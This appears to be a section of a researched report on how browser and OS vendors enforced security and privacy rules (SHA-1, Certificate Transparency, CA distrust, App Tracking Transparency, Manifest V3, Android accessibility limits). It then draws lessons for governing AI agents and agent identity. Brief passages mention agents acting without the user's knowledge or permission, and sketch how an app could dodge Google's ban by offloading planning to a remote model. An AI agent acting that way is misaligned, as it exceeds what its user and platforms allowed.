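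Website owners buy certificates from certificate authorities (CAs) or get them free. The browser vendor isn't part of that transaction, but if it stops trusting a CA, its browser shows a full-page warning to visitors of sites that use the CA's certificates, and the owners of those sites have to switch to another CA. A vendor can therefore end a CA's public certificate business without a fine or a court order.

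CAs behave accordingly. In November 2026 DigiCert, a large American CA, disclosed that an outsider had got into a database of customer information. *Certificate authority DigiCert reports data breach involving business customer info* (Greig, 2026) notes that the company didn't respond to Greig's questions but had posted a lengthy account on Mozilla's public bug tracker.

### Retiring SHA-1

CAs used SHA-1 to compute a certificate's digest, a short fingerprint, which they then signed. Signing a digest is safe only if nobody can produce two files with the same one. An attacker who could do so would create a harmless certificate and a dangerous one with the same digest, get a CA to sign the harmless one, and copy the signature to the other.

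SHA-1 digests are 160 bits long, so finding two inputs with the same digest by guesswork should take about 2^80 attempts. In 2005 researchers found a method that needed about 2^69, and computers kept getting cheaper. A website gained little by replacing its own SHA-1 certificate, because an attacker could still forge one for that site as long as browsers accepted SHA-1. Only browsers could fix this, by rejecting SHA-1 certificates from every site.

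Microsoft announced in November 2013 that Windows would stop accepting SHA-1 website certificates in 2017. Google introduced warnings in Chrome before that deadline, with stronger ones for certificates that expired later. From November 2014, Chrome 39 put a small yellow triangle on the padlock of sites whose SHA-1 certificates would still be valid in 2017. By Chrome 41, a few months later, those sites got a red cross, and sites whose certificates expired in 2016 got the triangle. Site owners could avoid the warnings by replacing their SHA-1 certificates.

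Certificate authorities had to stop issuing SHA-1 certificates on 1 January 2016. Chrome 56 began rejecting the remaining public ones in January 2017, Firefox finished doing so in February, and Microsoft's browsers followed in May. On 23 February 2017, Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 digest, which they had produced with about 2^63 computations.

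The ban had exceptions. Companies could use SHA-1 on their internal networks for about two more years. Mozilla also let Symantec, then one of the largest CAs, issue a few late SHA-1 certificates to the payment company Worldpay, because thousands of card terminals couldn't handle the replacement. WoSign, a Chinese CA, evaded the ban by backdating new SHA-1 certificates. Browser vendors found out in 2016 and stopped trusting WoSign.

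Google is now retiring another signature method much faster. On 3 December 2026, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that Google intends to make Chrome stop trusting CA keys that use ECDSA P-256 from 15 March 2027, as part of preparing for quantum computers. Affected sites have just over three months to get new certificates before their visitors see a full-page warning. Such a short deadline would have been very disruptive in 2014, but many sites now renew their certificates automatically.

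### From "Not secure" to asking first

For years Chrome marked encrypted pages with a padlock and gave unencrypted pages a neutral icon. Google (2016) acknowledged studies showing that people don't perceive a missing padlock as a warning, so it planned to label unencrypted pages directly, in stages.

In January 2017, Chrome 56 began to label unencrypted pages "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers. That October, Chrome extended the label to any unencrypted page on which the user typed something, and to all unencrypted pages in Incognito mode. From July 2018, the label covered every unencrypted page. Google then made its marker for encrypted pages less prominent, because it now regarded encryption as the minimum. TechRadar's *Google pushes harder for HTTPS with new security notifications for Chrome* reported that Chrome 69 would drop the green padlock and Chrome 70 would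 turn the grey warning red. In practice, the warning turned red once the user typed something into the page.

| Date | Encrypted share of pages opened in Chrome | Treatment of unencrypted pages |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | About 30–45% | Neutral icon |
| September 2016 | More than half on desktop | Neutral icon |
| October 2017 | 64% on Android | "Not secure" where users type, and in Incognito |
| About 2020 | 95–99% | "Not secure" everywhere |
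| October 2025 | Nearly 97% to over 99%, public sites only | The same, with an optional warning before connecting |

The 2015, 2020 and 2025 figures come from *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025), and the 2017 figure comes from Google's *Say “yes” to HTTPS*.

The labels don't explain all of this growth, since more than half of desktop page loads were already encrypted before Chrome showed the first one. Google's search engine had ranked encrypted sites slightly higher since 2014, and browsers had begun to withhold new functions, such as access to the user's location, from unencrypted pages.

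Free certificates probably mattered at least as much. Most CAs used to charge for certificates, and site owners had to install and replace each one by hand. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit CA backed by Mozilla and others, began offering free certificates to the public in December 2015. Its software automatically proves control of the domain, installs the certificate and renews it. Without Let's Encrypt, Google would have been requiring hobbyists and small clubs to pay a yearly fee or have their sites carry a warning. Automation has since let vendors set stricter rules. Ristić (2026), in *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates*, notes that from March 2029 no certificate may last longer than 47 days, which would be intolerable for anyone replacing them by hand.

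After 2020 the encrypted share barely moved. Some of the remaining unencrypted traffic was less worrying than it looked, because it came from private addresses such as the settings page of a home router. No CA can easily issue a certificate for 192.168.0.1, because that address belongs to a different device in every house. When Thompson and colleagues excluded private sites, the encrypted share rose from 84% to nearly 97% on Linux and from 95% to 98% on Windows.

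Attackers could still exploit the rest. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026), in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, list three weaknesses of the label. People often overlook it. It appears only after the browser has connected, when an attacker may already have seen or changed the data. It never appears for an unencrypted address that immediately forwards the visitor to an encrypted one.

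Google's solution was a setting, available in Chrome since 2022, that tries HTTPS for every site and asks the user before falling back to HTTP. Google tested it as the default for a small percentage of users in Chrome 141. The median user saw less than one warning a week, and 95% saw fewer than three. Chrome kept the numbers low by exempting private sites and not repeating the warning for sites the user visited regularly. Google also contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted visits. Thompson and colleagues found that many of these companies had never given switching to HTTPS any attention, although it wasn't especially hard.

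Google planned to turn the setting on for more than a billion users of Enhanced Safe Browsing in April 2026, and for everyone in October with Chrome 154. The Japanese software site 窓の杜's *「Google Chrome 154」が公開、HTTP接続時に警告する「Ask before HTTP」が既定有効に* (2026) dates the release to 22 September, with the warning on by default, and DeBlasio and colleagues confirmed on 21 October that all users had it. People can still click through the warning or turn it off. Google expects most users to see it rarely, according to *Google Chrome is done warning you about insecure websites after the fact* (Oberoi, 2026).

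Google took almost ten years to get from the first label to a default warning, and it waited to interrupt users until very few sites would trigger the warning. A vendor that did the same with agents would first label those that didn't identify themselves, and block them only once most agents did.

### Certificate Transparency

Warnings about unencrypted pages don't help when a CA issues a valid certificate to the wrong person. In July 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, and issued at least 531 fraudulent certificates, including one that worked for every Google site. Someone used the Google certificate to intercept the connections of about 300,000 users, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar noticed the break-in that month and revoked some certificates, but didn't disclose what had happened. The fraud became public at the end of August, after an Iranian user asked on a Google forum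 why Chrome was showing a warning. Chrome had a built-in list of the keys that Google's sites should use, but most sites had no such protection. Browser vendors removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted CAs, and it went bankrupt in September.

DigiNotar could hide the problem because nobody outside a CA could see what it had issued. Google engineers proposed Certificate Transparency, under which CAs submit certificates to public logs that anyone can read. It works as follows:

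1. A website asks a CA for a certificate, and the CA checks that the applicant controls the domain.
2. The CA sends a draft of the certificate to several logs, which different organisations run.
3. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT). This is a receipt with the time of submission and a promise to add the certificate within a fixed period.
4. The CA usually puts the receipts inside the final certificate and gives it to the website.
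5. When someone visits the site, the browser checks for receipts from enough logs that it recognises. If they are missing, it refuses the connection.
6. Domain owners, researchers and monitoring companies search the logs for certificates that nobody should have issued.

The logs are append-only, so an operator can add entries but can't change or remove one without being caught. Suppose a log holds four certificates. The operator computes a digest of each, h1 to h4, then combines them in pairs, so that h12 is the digest of h1 and h2 together and h34 is the digest of h3 and h4. The operator then combines h12 and h34 into one digest, the root of this tree of digests, and signs it. To prove that the third certificate is in the log, the operator supplies only h4 and h12. Anyone can compute h3 from the certificate, combine it with h4 to get h34, combine that with h12 and compare the result with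 the signed root. Such a proof takes about log2(n) digests for a log of n certificates, or about 30 for a billion certificates.

If the operator altered an old certificate, the root would change. A similar short proof shows that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. The operator could still show different trees to different people, but it would have to sign two contradictory roots, and anyone who obtained both could prove that it had done so.

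Log operators also report problems publicly. On the night of 8 August 2026, the log Tuscolo2026h2 rejected most submissions for half an hour. Valsorda (2026) reported this to a public mailing list within two days, in *Tuscolo2026h2 write-path degradation on August 9th*. The log still met its 60-second limit for adding every certificate it accepted, but it published a new signed root late up to three times.

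Chrome required receipts for certificates issued after 30 April 2018, about six months later than Google had first planned. Apple introduced a similar rule that October, and Firefox followed in 2025. These later dates hardly mattered to CAs, because few websites would want a certificate that didn't work in Chrome. The next generation, Merkle Tree Certificates, which Ristić expects in production by the end of 2027, will combine the certificate and the log entry in one system, so CAs won't be able to issue a certificate without logging it.

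### What the logs have caught

In September 2015, Google found certificates for google.com in the logs that it had never requested. Symantec had issued them, apparently as tests.

A more serious case came in September 2026, when attackers took over the systems behind the country domains of Ghana (.gh), Sierra Leone (.sl) and American Samoa (.as). By changing address records, they could pass the CAs' automatic checks for other people's domains. *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (Google, 2026) found no reason to blame the CAs. Google blocked the certificates the attackers had obtained for its domains, then searched the logs for other victims.

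Outsiders could also find the certificates in the public logs. Google hadn't named the affected domains, but Domain Brief's *Angreifer kapern .gh, .sl und .as und erhalten Zertifikate für Google-Domains*, a German newsletter report, found google.com.gh, youtube.sl and several others there, along with the dates. CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* (2026) reports that the Australian publication iTnews compared the logs with Chrome's blocklist and counted 32 certificates. Anyone can repeat that comparison, but nobody has reproduced the count.

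The dates also show the system's main weakness: logs expose a bad certificate but don't stop a CA from issuing it, and someone still has to check them. Most of the certificates that Domain Brief lists stayed valid for four to six days. In an earlier case, Fina, a Croatian CA, began issuing unauthorised certificates for Cloudflare's 1.1.1.1 service in February 2024, and nobody reported them until September 2025.

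### Removing trust from Symantec and Entrust

After the 2015 incident, Google required Symantec to log all its certificates from 1 June 2016, nearly two years before it required the same of all certificate authorities. In January 2017 a researcher used a public Mozilla forum to report more suspicious certificates. *Google plans to distrust all current Symantec certificates* (Böck, 2017) reports that some were for domains whose owners hadn't asked for them. According to Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), the investigation found that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known for some time about security problems at those organisations.

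Google couldn't delete Symantec from the list without breaking a large part of the web. It first proposed that each new Chrome release accept only more recent Symantec certificates, according to a summary by SANS Internet Storm Center. Chrome 59 would reject those older than 33 months, Chrome 60 those older than 27, and so on. After months of public argument, Google settled on a simpler and slower plan, which Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes.

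| Chrome version | Release | Symantec certificates that stopped working |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | March 2018 | Those issued after 1 December 2017 |
| 66 | April 2018 | Those issued before 1 June 2016 |
| 70 | October 2018, spread over several weeks | Nearly all the rest |

Google stopped trusting the oldest certificates early because they predated its logging order, so outsiders had the least evidence about them. The browser's developer tools warned developers in advance, and by April Google's *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018) was telling site owners that their sites would break. The exceptions included intermediate CAs that Google and Apple ran under Symantec's roots. Google's justification, that those CAs were independently operated and audited, was reasonable, but Google was also deciding in its own favour.

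In August 2017, Symantec agreed to sell its certificate business to DigiCert for about $950 million and a stake in DigiCert.

*Entrust in Trouble* (Ristić, 2024) traced Entrust's difficulties with Mozilla and other root programmes back to 2020. Hours after the article appeared, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates. Google cited six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve, rather than any single disaster. In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, Wilkinson (2024) replied for Entrust that the company was disappointed and committed to improvement. Mozilla nevertheless made a similar decision a month later, and in early 2025 Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo, another CA.

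By then the logs had made removing a CA much less disruptive for its customers. Symantec's customers had to replace working certificates, some of them twice. Entrust's customers could keep theirs until they expired, because Chrome rejected only certificates whose log receipts were dated after 11 November 2024. Chrome used the logs' date because a CA writes the date in the certificate and could falsify it, as WoSign had done. Companies could override the block on their own machines, and it didn't apply to iPhones, where Apple doesn't let Chrome use Google's list of trusted CAs.

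Vendors can also act within hours. On 17 October 2026 a researcher showed that eight keys belonging to eMudhra, an Indian CA, were so weak that anyone could work them out and impersonate any website. According to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), Firefox and Chrome blocked the keys the same day, Apple on the 19th and Microsoft on the 20th, but much other software stayed exposed until somebody updated it. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) reports that Chrome users didn't have to restart the browser.

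Five days after the report, eMudhra's board decided to leave the business. According to *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store*, the Chrome Root Program still wasn't satisfied with the company's answers about how it handled keys, so it also stopped accepting new certificates from eMudhra's remaining root after 16 November. The emergency affected ordinary users too. djackson's *eMudhra*, the public incident file at Mozilla, links to complaints that two Indian government websites, one of them for registering small businesses, would no longer load.

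### How much of this would work for agents

Browsers refused any certificate that lacked a trusted signature and, later, a receipt. The burden of proof therefore fell on the website and its CA, not on the browser vendor to show that a particular certificate was fraudulent. People outside the browser vendors could then check the public record, and they made several of the discoveries. The campaign also met most of the five conditions that the removal of Flash had met, including a working substitute and a way to measure compliance.

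An identity rule for agents could copy much of this system. Each company that runs agents could hold a signing key, CAs could vouch for the keys, and a public log could list them. The keys would be few, small and harmless to publish. But every public website needs a certificate, whereas only agents would need to sign their requests, so Maria's calendar couldn't refuse all unsigned requests without also blocking Maria.

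An audit rule for agents could borrow less from the certificate logs. A certificate is a few kilobytes that a website already shows every visitor, yet companies complained that the logs revealed the names of internal systems and unannounced products. An agent may take hundreds of actions for one task, and a useful record of them would contain Maria's emails and her suppliers' prices. The logs' operators could publish only digests, which would prove that nobody had altered the record later, but a stranger couldn't tell from a digest whether the agent had read the payroll.

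## How permission rules changed tracking, ad blocking and phone automation

Vendors have more experience setting permissions than making other companies' software identify itself or keep records. A permission change leaves a technology in place but changes who must ask before using it. Apple changed advertising on the iPhone this way in 2021, and Google did the same to browser extensions over the following five years. Google has also tried repeatedly since 2017 to restrict Android apps that operate other apps, and these attempts are the closest precedent for rules on phone agents.

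### Apple's tracking prompt

Every iPhone has an Identifier for Advertisers (IDFA), a random string that iOS supplies to apps. All apps on the phone get the same string, so an ad firm with code in both a game and a shopping app can tell that the same person uses them, much as it can use third-party cookies to recognize someone across websites. Until April 2021, apps could read the IDFA unless the user had found the setting that turned it off.

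With iOS 14.5, Apple reversed this default by introducing App Tracking Transparency (ATT). An app that wants the IDFA now has to show a prompt asking the user for permission to track her across other companies' apps and websites. If she refuses, iOS gives the app a string of zeros instead. She can also turn off all such requests in the settings.

ATT combines this technical block with a written rule. It forbids developers to identify a device by other means, such as fingerprinting, but iOS can't easily detect when an ad firm's server is doing so. Apple also wrote the definition of tracking, which covers linking data from different companies. Its own advertising business uses data from the App Store and mostly falls outside that definition. Competition authorities have since examined this difference in treatment.

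Most people refused to let apps track them. Adjust, a company that measures advertising, found that 16% of users allowed tracking in May 2021 and reported 25% in 2022, according to IAPP's *Apple's ATT opt-in rates at 25% overall*. The share has since risen to 38% in early 2026, according to Adjust's *Mobile App Use Grew Globally In 2025 With Continued Move To Multi-Platform* (2026).

These rates depend on whom the company counts. Rosenfelder's *Redefining ATT opt-in measurement* gives a rate of 40% for AppsFlyer, another measurement company, but only 30% if the total includes people who never see the prompt because they have blocked requests or Apple restricts their accounts. In 2025 IT Brief UK reported higher AppsFlyer averages of just under 51% in France and 47% in Germany. Both measurement companies sell services to advertisers and have data on only some apps, so none of these figures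 describes iPhone users as a whole.

Even the lower rates overstate how much tracking is still possible. If a game shows Maria an ad for a shopping app, the ad firm can use the IDFA to link the ad to her purchase only if she has allowed tracking in both apps. If 40% of people agreed each time and their answers were independent, the firm could do this in 16% of cases. The real share is probably higher, because many people give the same answer in every app.

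In February 2022, David Wehner, the finance chief of Facebook's owner, Meta, forecast that Apple's changes would cost the company about $10 billion that year. That was nearly 9% of its 2021 advertising revenue, which Fortune (2022) puts at roughly $115 billion. Meta had publicly opposed ATT, and its forecast is not a measured loss, but it still shows how much money depended on a single default.

### What changed inside the apps

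Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues (2022), in *Goodbye Tracking?*, compared two versions of 1,759 apps from the UK App Store, one from before iOS 14 and one updated since. They examined each app's code, then ran it on an iPhone for 30 seconds without touching anything and recorded what it sent. The older versions ran on a phone that permitted tracking and the newer ones on a phone set to refuse it. After excluding apps that wouldn't install or run properly, they had 1,685 pairs.

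| Measure | Before ATT | After ATT |
|---|---|---|
| Apps that sent the IDFA | 26.0% | None |
| Average number of tracking libraries per app | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Average number of tracking domains contacted | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Apps that sent the iPhone's model | 60.2% | 74.5% |
| Apps that sent the version of iOS | 79.9% | 86.9% |

A tracking library is ready-made code from an advertising or analytics company that a developer includes in an app. The first row shows that Apple's block worked completely when the user refused. The other rows show that developers kept almost all their tracking code, and that apps sent slightly more of the details useful for fingerprinting. Developers also use a phone's model and software version to fix crashes, so the increase doesn't prove fingerprinting.

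Kollnig and colleagues observed nine apps sending device details to Umeng, a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, whose server returned an identifier that was the same across apps. This broke Apple's rules, and the researchers reported it to Apple in November 2021. In February 2022, some apps were still doing it. Others were exchanging similar amounts of data with a new Umeng address under an extra layer of encryption, so the researchers could no longer read the data. They didn't see the behaviour on iOS 15, but they could test only about ten apps on that version.

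The true number may be higher than nine apps, because the method could detect only identifiers that came back to the phone in readable form. A large company can match people on its own servers, using their IP addresses or the accounts they sign in with, and leave no trace on the phone.

Apple's privacy labels, introduced with iOS 14, were weaker because they relied on developers' own declarations. Of the tested apps, 22.2% claimed to collect no data. Four-fifths of those contained at least one tracking library, and more than two-thirds contacted a known tracking domain as soon as they opened. Some developers may not have known what the libraries collected. A rule requiring agents to describe their own behaviour would have the same problem unless someone checked the descriptions.

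ATT did little visible harm to the supply of apps. *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* (Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues, 2026) compared similar apps on the App Store and Google Play over the eighteen months around ATT's introduction. Fewer new apps appeared on the App Store at first, but the number recovered within weeks. Developers used slightly fewer advertising tools and slightly more payment tools. The study couldn't observe developers' profits, and the researchers acknowledge that other forms of tracking may have replaced the IDFA. If so, developers may have coped partly because ATT stopped less tracking than Apple intended.

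Kollnig and colleagues found it worrying that a few changes by Apple seemed to have done more for data protection in apps than years of work by regulators. European law already required consent for most of this tracking, but many apps had ignored it. Apple was more effective because it could withhold the IDFA from every app at once, without investigating any of them. The same change probably strengthened companies that already had a lot of data about their own users, including Apple.

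### A narrower function for ad blockers

A browser extension comes with a manifest, a file that lists the permissions it needs. Under Manifest V2, the second version of Chrome's format, ad blockers used a function called webRequest. When a user opened a news site, Chrome notified the blocker of each image, script and ad before fetching it, and the blocker's own code could cancel the request.

Manifest V3 replaced this with declarativeNetRequest. The blocker gives Chrome a list of rules in advance, such as "block everything from this ad server", and Chrome applies them. Chrome guarantees each extension 30,000 built-in rules, with a shared limit of 330,000 for all the extensions in a browser. Chrome also shuts down an extension's idle background code. Ad-block developers feared this would let some ads through.

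Google's *Manifest V2 phase-out begins* (2024) describes the aim of the change as better security, privacy, performance and trustworthiness. Some extensions had indeed stolen data, inserted ads into pages or used people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Manifest V3 also bans extensions from downloading and running new code after Google has reviewed them, which closes a loophole in the review process.

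The case for restricting webRequest in particular is weaker. With the user's permission, an extension can still observe requests and read pages under V3, so a data thief loses less than an ad blocker does. *Manifest V3 Unveiled* (2024) examined malicious extensions in both formats and reported that 290 of them, or 56% of the group in question, could work under V3 if they declared which of their files websites could load. The figure applies only to that collection, but it suggests that many attackers could adapt. The performance argument is also questionable, because earlier research found that V2 ad blockers didn't significantly slow the browser.

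Google makes most of its money from advertising, so many people suspected another motive. Its internal reasoning isn't public, but V3, unlike the plan to remove third-party cookies, didn't threaten Google's revenue, and Google completed it.

Google's *Manifest V2 support timeline* gives most of the schedule:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2022 | The Chrome Web Store stops accepting new public V2 extensions |
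| June 2024 | Some users of Chrome's test versions see warnings |
| October 2024 | Chrome starts turning off V2 extensions, but users can turn them back on |
| July 2025 | Ordinary users can no longer turn them back on |
| 31 August 2026 | The store removes all remaining V2 extensions |

Google exempted businesses but planned to end the exemption with Chrome 139, in the summer of 2025. Some people used hidden switches to keep V2 extensions running for longer. Chrome 150 and 151 were expected to remove those switches in mid-2026, according to The Next Web's *Google is about to disable uBlock Origin*. Chrome Unboxed points out that V2 extensions still installed on old versions of Chrome can't get security fixes through the store.

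The change spread to other browsers because they share Chrome's open code. According to TechSpot, Google engineer Devlin Cronin called the V2 code technical debt that was too complex to maintain, and the developer of the ad blocker uBlock Origin expected Opera to drop V2 too. Microsoft told businesses to finish moving off V2 before Edge ended support. Brave chose to host four popular V2 extensions itself, according to *Google removes all MV2 extensions from web store*, a post on its community forum. Mozilla said Firefox would support both versions. *Agentic AI* (2026) observes that users now have to switch browsers to escape the restriction.

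### Did ad blocking get worse?

The best available test, *Privacy vs. Profit* (2025) from Goethe University Frankfurt, found little difference between the V2 and V3 versions of Adblock Plus, AdGuard, Stands and uBlock Origin. The researchers visited 114 websites with each version in parallel, accepted cookies, scrolled down the page, and counted the ads and trackers that remained. They ran the test ten times.

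The two groups differed by an average of 0.04 blocked ads per site, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The V3 blockers also showed no significant loss in tracker blocking, and the V3 version of Stands blocked about six more trackers per site than its predecessor. Two more samples, of 191 and 185 websites, gave similar results. However, the V3 blockers left more empty boxes where ads had been.

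This is good evidence that people with a mainstream ad blocker kept most of their protection on ordinary sites. It is weaker evidence about difficult sites, because the researchers excluded 81 of their initial 195 websites, including those that try to defeat ad blockers. On such sites a blocker may need to respond in ways that a fixed list of rules can't express, so the loss of protection could be larger.

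The result also reflects years of bargaining and engineering, in which Google raised the limits on rules after complaints and developers rewrote their products before the deadline. uBlock Origin's developer released a separate V3 version, uBlock Origin Lite, which had about 300,000 Chrome users in August 2024, compared with more than 34 million for the original. Most uBlock Origin users therefore still had to change extensions when Google turned V2 off.

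### Android apps that operate other apps

On Android, password managers, automation apps and malware all came to depend on the accessibility interface that screen readers use. A 2022 Google analysis, reproduced in *Security and Privacy Product Inclusion* (2024), ranked tricking people into enabling an accessibility service as the second most damaging malware technique.

Google first tried to stop all but assistive apps from using the accessibility interface in November 2017. It gave developers 30 days to comply or have their apps removed from Google Play. PhoneArena's *Google to remove apps that use Accessibility Services* lists the password manager LastPass and the automation app Tasker among those affected. CommonsWare's *AccessibilityServices, Play Store Bans, and API Design* (2017) pointed out that Google had put some harmless functions, such as swiping on the fingerprint sensor, only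 in the accessibility interface. Under the new policy, only apps for disabled people could have used them.

Google paused the ban within weeks to consider "responsible and innovative uses", according to an email that Android Police (2017) published. Developers had no substitute for the permission Google had tried to withdraw. When it tried again in 2021, alternatives existed for many of the affected functions, according to XDA Developers' *Google is trying to limit what apps can use an Accessibility Service*. The 2021 rules were also less strict. From November, developers had to declare why they used the interface, and apps that weren't accessibility tools had to explain their use of it to users and get their consent.

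The current rule targets agents. Since 28 January 2026, Google Play has barred apps from using the accessibility interface to plan and carry out actions autonomously. Google's *Preview* (2025) argues that such apps could change settings without permission, get around privacy controls and act without the user's knowledge. Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API* still allows automation that follows a fixed script written by a person. For example, an app may silence Maria's phone whenever her calendar shows a meeting, but it may not read her supplier's message, work out that the meeting should move to Friday and tap through the calendar to move it.

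Google exempts accessibility tools if the autonomous function serves their main purpose of helping disabled people. A general voice assistant doesn't qualify, even if it helps some users who can't easily touch the screen. Google could therefore allow one app and ban another that presses the same buttons in the same order, because they were designed for different users. This protects assistive technology better than an outright ban would, but Google must judge each app's purpose from a form, a video and its store listing.

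A store's rules also have limited reach. *A Systematic Survey on Android API Usage for Data-Driven Analytics with Smartphones* (2021) noted that developers could avoid Google Play's accessibility policy by distributing apps elsewhere. Google has since moved more of the enforcement into Android itself. In Android 16, a bank can mark its login page as sensitive, which hides it from any app that hasn't declared itself an accessibility tool. Google says it keeps apps that falsely declare this out of the store and blocks them on users' phones.

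Android 17 goes further for people who turn on Advanced Protection, an optional high-security mode. The mode removes accessibility access from every app not labelled as an accessibility tool, according to Google's *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026). In *Android 17 Beta 2 starts clamping down on apps*, Android Authority tested this with dynamicSpot, an app that displays floating notifications, and couldn't grant it access without turning the mode off. Help Net Security's *What's new in Android 17?* reports that the final release, which reached Pixel phones first, includes the restriction.

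Most phones don't use Advanced Protection, so their owners can still grant access to other apps. Google is also creating official ways for agents to work. Mehta (2026) reports in *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision* that a test version of the next Android update has a settings page for tracking the agents on a phone. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features* that European regulators have ordered Google to let rival assistants act in Android apps.

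### Do people understand what they allow?

Users often don't read permission prompts and make a decision, though permission systems usually assume that they do. In *Tricking Johnny into Granting Web Permissions* (2020), researchers built a browser game that requested camera access during play. About half of a small group of participants clicked "allow" without realising what they had done. Chrome's short delay, which is meant to prevent such accidents, helped many of the others notice.

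People pay less attention to warnings they see repeatedly. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes a brain-imaging experiment in which activity in the visual processing centre fell as participants saw the same security warnings again. Someone who learns to dismiss warnings in one program may also dismiss similar ones elsewhere. Attention recovers after a break, and changing a warning's appearance also helps.

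The ATT figures suggest people respond to when and how an app asks. Rosenfelder found that 45% agreed when the prompt came after they had started using an app, compared with 36% at the beginning. He attributes this to growing trust, though people who dislike an app may leave before they see the later prompt. Adjust's *ATT opt-in rates* (2025) credits better prompt design and messaging for part of the long-term rise. A higher opt-in rate may therefore mean that developers have become more persuasive, so it isn't good evidence that users understand tracking better.

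Agents would make this problem worse. If Maria's agent asked separately for permission to read the email thread, change the calendar and reply, ten such errands a day would mean thirty prompts, and she would probably soon approve them without reading them. If it asked only once, she would have to agree to actions that neither she nor the agent could yet describe.

Sometimes a vendor can avoid the prompt by making the permission part of the task. In Android 17's contact picker, the user selects the people whose details an app may see, and the app never gets the rest of the address book. Maria could similarly select the one meeting her agent may change. This works less well for the email thread, because finding the right thread is part of the agent's task.

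### Rules that software can enforce

Permission changes can alter the behaviour of thousands of companies at once, because most people keep the default and developers have to accept the operating system's rules. These changes work best when the vendor controls what it restricts. Apple can replace the advertising identifier (IDFA) with zeros because iOS supplies it, and Google can restrict which extensions block ads because Chrome fetches the ads.

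They work much less well when the rule covers what a company does with information it already has. Apple could ban fingerprinting, but Umeng did the matching on its own server. Google's ban on autonomous Android apps has a similar weakness. An app could send the screen's contents to a remote AI model and receive one instruction at a time, such as "press the third button". The planning would happen in a data centre, and the code on the phone might look much like an ordinary automation tool.

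Google can block whole categories of apps from using the accessibility interface, as it does in Advanced Protection, without having to determine whether each app is planning anything. But password managers and simple automation apps then lose access along with the agents.

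## Telling agents apart from people and from each other

A rule for agents is hard to enforce if nobody can tell which software is an agent. When Maria's agent moves her meeting, other people may want to know which program is running, who made it, whom it acts for, and whether the program or Maria made the change. "Agent identity" can mean any of these four things, and a mechanism that establishes one often doesn't help establish the others.

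People need to know different things about an agent. A security team tracking down a faulty update needs to know the program and its version, and a regulator needs to know who made it. The supplier who gets an odd reply mostly wants to know whether the agent acts for Maria and whether she wrote the message herself.

"Which program" can mean several things. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the trained model, the configured agent (the model plus its instructions and tools) and the running copy. Two agents can share a model and behave very differently, and one agent can run as thousands of copies at once. *AI Identity* also points out that a credential can verify an agent's identity without guaranteeing its behavior.

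### Why an agent looks like its owner

After Maria signs in to her web calendar, the site recognises her by a cookie and treats any request that carries it as hers until the cookie expires or she signs out. This period is called a session. An agent in her browser uses the same session, so its requests carry her cookie and her browser's name and come from her internet address. If the agent moves a meeting, the calendar's log will usually show only that Maria moved it.

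The browser attaches the user's cookies automatically, so the AI model doesn't need to see them. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a blog post by a former Mozilla employee, concludes that an agent with all of the user's cookies and passwords is "basically the user". An agent with none of them is just another visitor to the site and can't buy or change anything on the user's behalf.

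Logs on the computer also may not show whether a person or an agent changed a file. Windows normally runs a program under the account of the person who started it, so the change is recorded under that person's account in either case. More detailed logging can add the program's name, which helps if the agent is a separate program but not if it works inside a browser that the person also uses.

Browsers have long had one way to declare automation. Under a web standard called WebDriver, a browser controlled by another program sets a flag that websites can read. But the flag covers only some methods of control, and anyone who builds a browser from Chrome's open-source code can remove it.

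Connectors make it easier to tell the agent from Maria. The calendar company issues the token to a named application, so it can record that a change came through the agent's connector and not through her browser. Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth 2.0, the usual standard for these tokens, handles a single handover of authority well but not a chain of them. If Maria's agent passes part of the job to a second agent, the calendar company may have no reliable way to trace the second agent's authority back to her.

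Many companies don't use the identity tools they already have. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. If five agents share a key, the log can't show which of them deleted a file.

### Signed programs and separate Windows accounts

Code signing is the oldest mechanism that could help. It shows who published a program and that nobody has altered it. Developers get a signing certificate from Apple for Apple's systems, and usually from a commercial certification authority for Windows. Android developer verification has a similar aim for apps from outside Google's store.

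A program's signature doesn't show whom the program acts for or which clicks it made. The signature may not even cover the agent, because many command-line agents are scripts that run inside a general-purpose program such as Node.js, and the signature that Windows checks may belong to Node.js. The company can also change the AI model on its server without changing the signed file.

Microsoft is trying to let Windows distinguish an agent's actions from its user's. Its *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes Copilot Actions, an experimental agent that is off by default. When the user turns it on, Windows creates a separate standard account for the agent, with its own desktop. Anything the agent starts runs under that account, so Windows can tell its work from the user's. Microsoft also requires agents that integrate with Windows to carry a trusted signature, so that Microsoft can revoke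 and block bad agents.

This account exists only on Maria's PC. If the agent opens her web calendar there and signs in as Maria, the calendar's log still records its actions as hers. An agent's identity works beyond one machine only if other services recognise it too. Microsoft provides for this in Entra, the directory in which many companies keep their employees' accounts. An agent can have its own entry there, and a company's administrators can grant and withdraw that entry's rights without changing Maria's.

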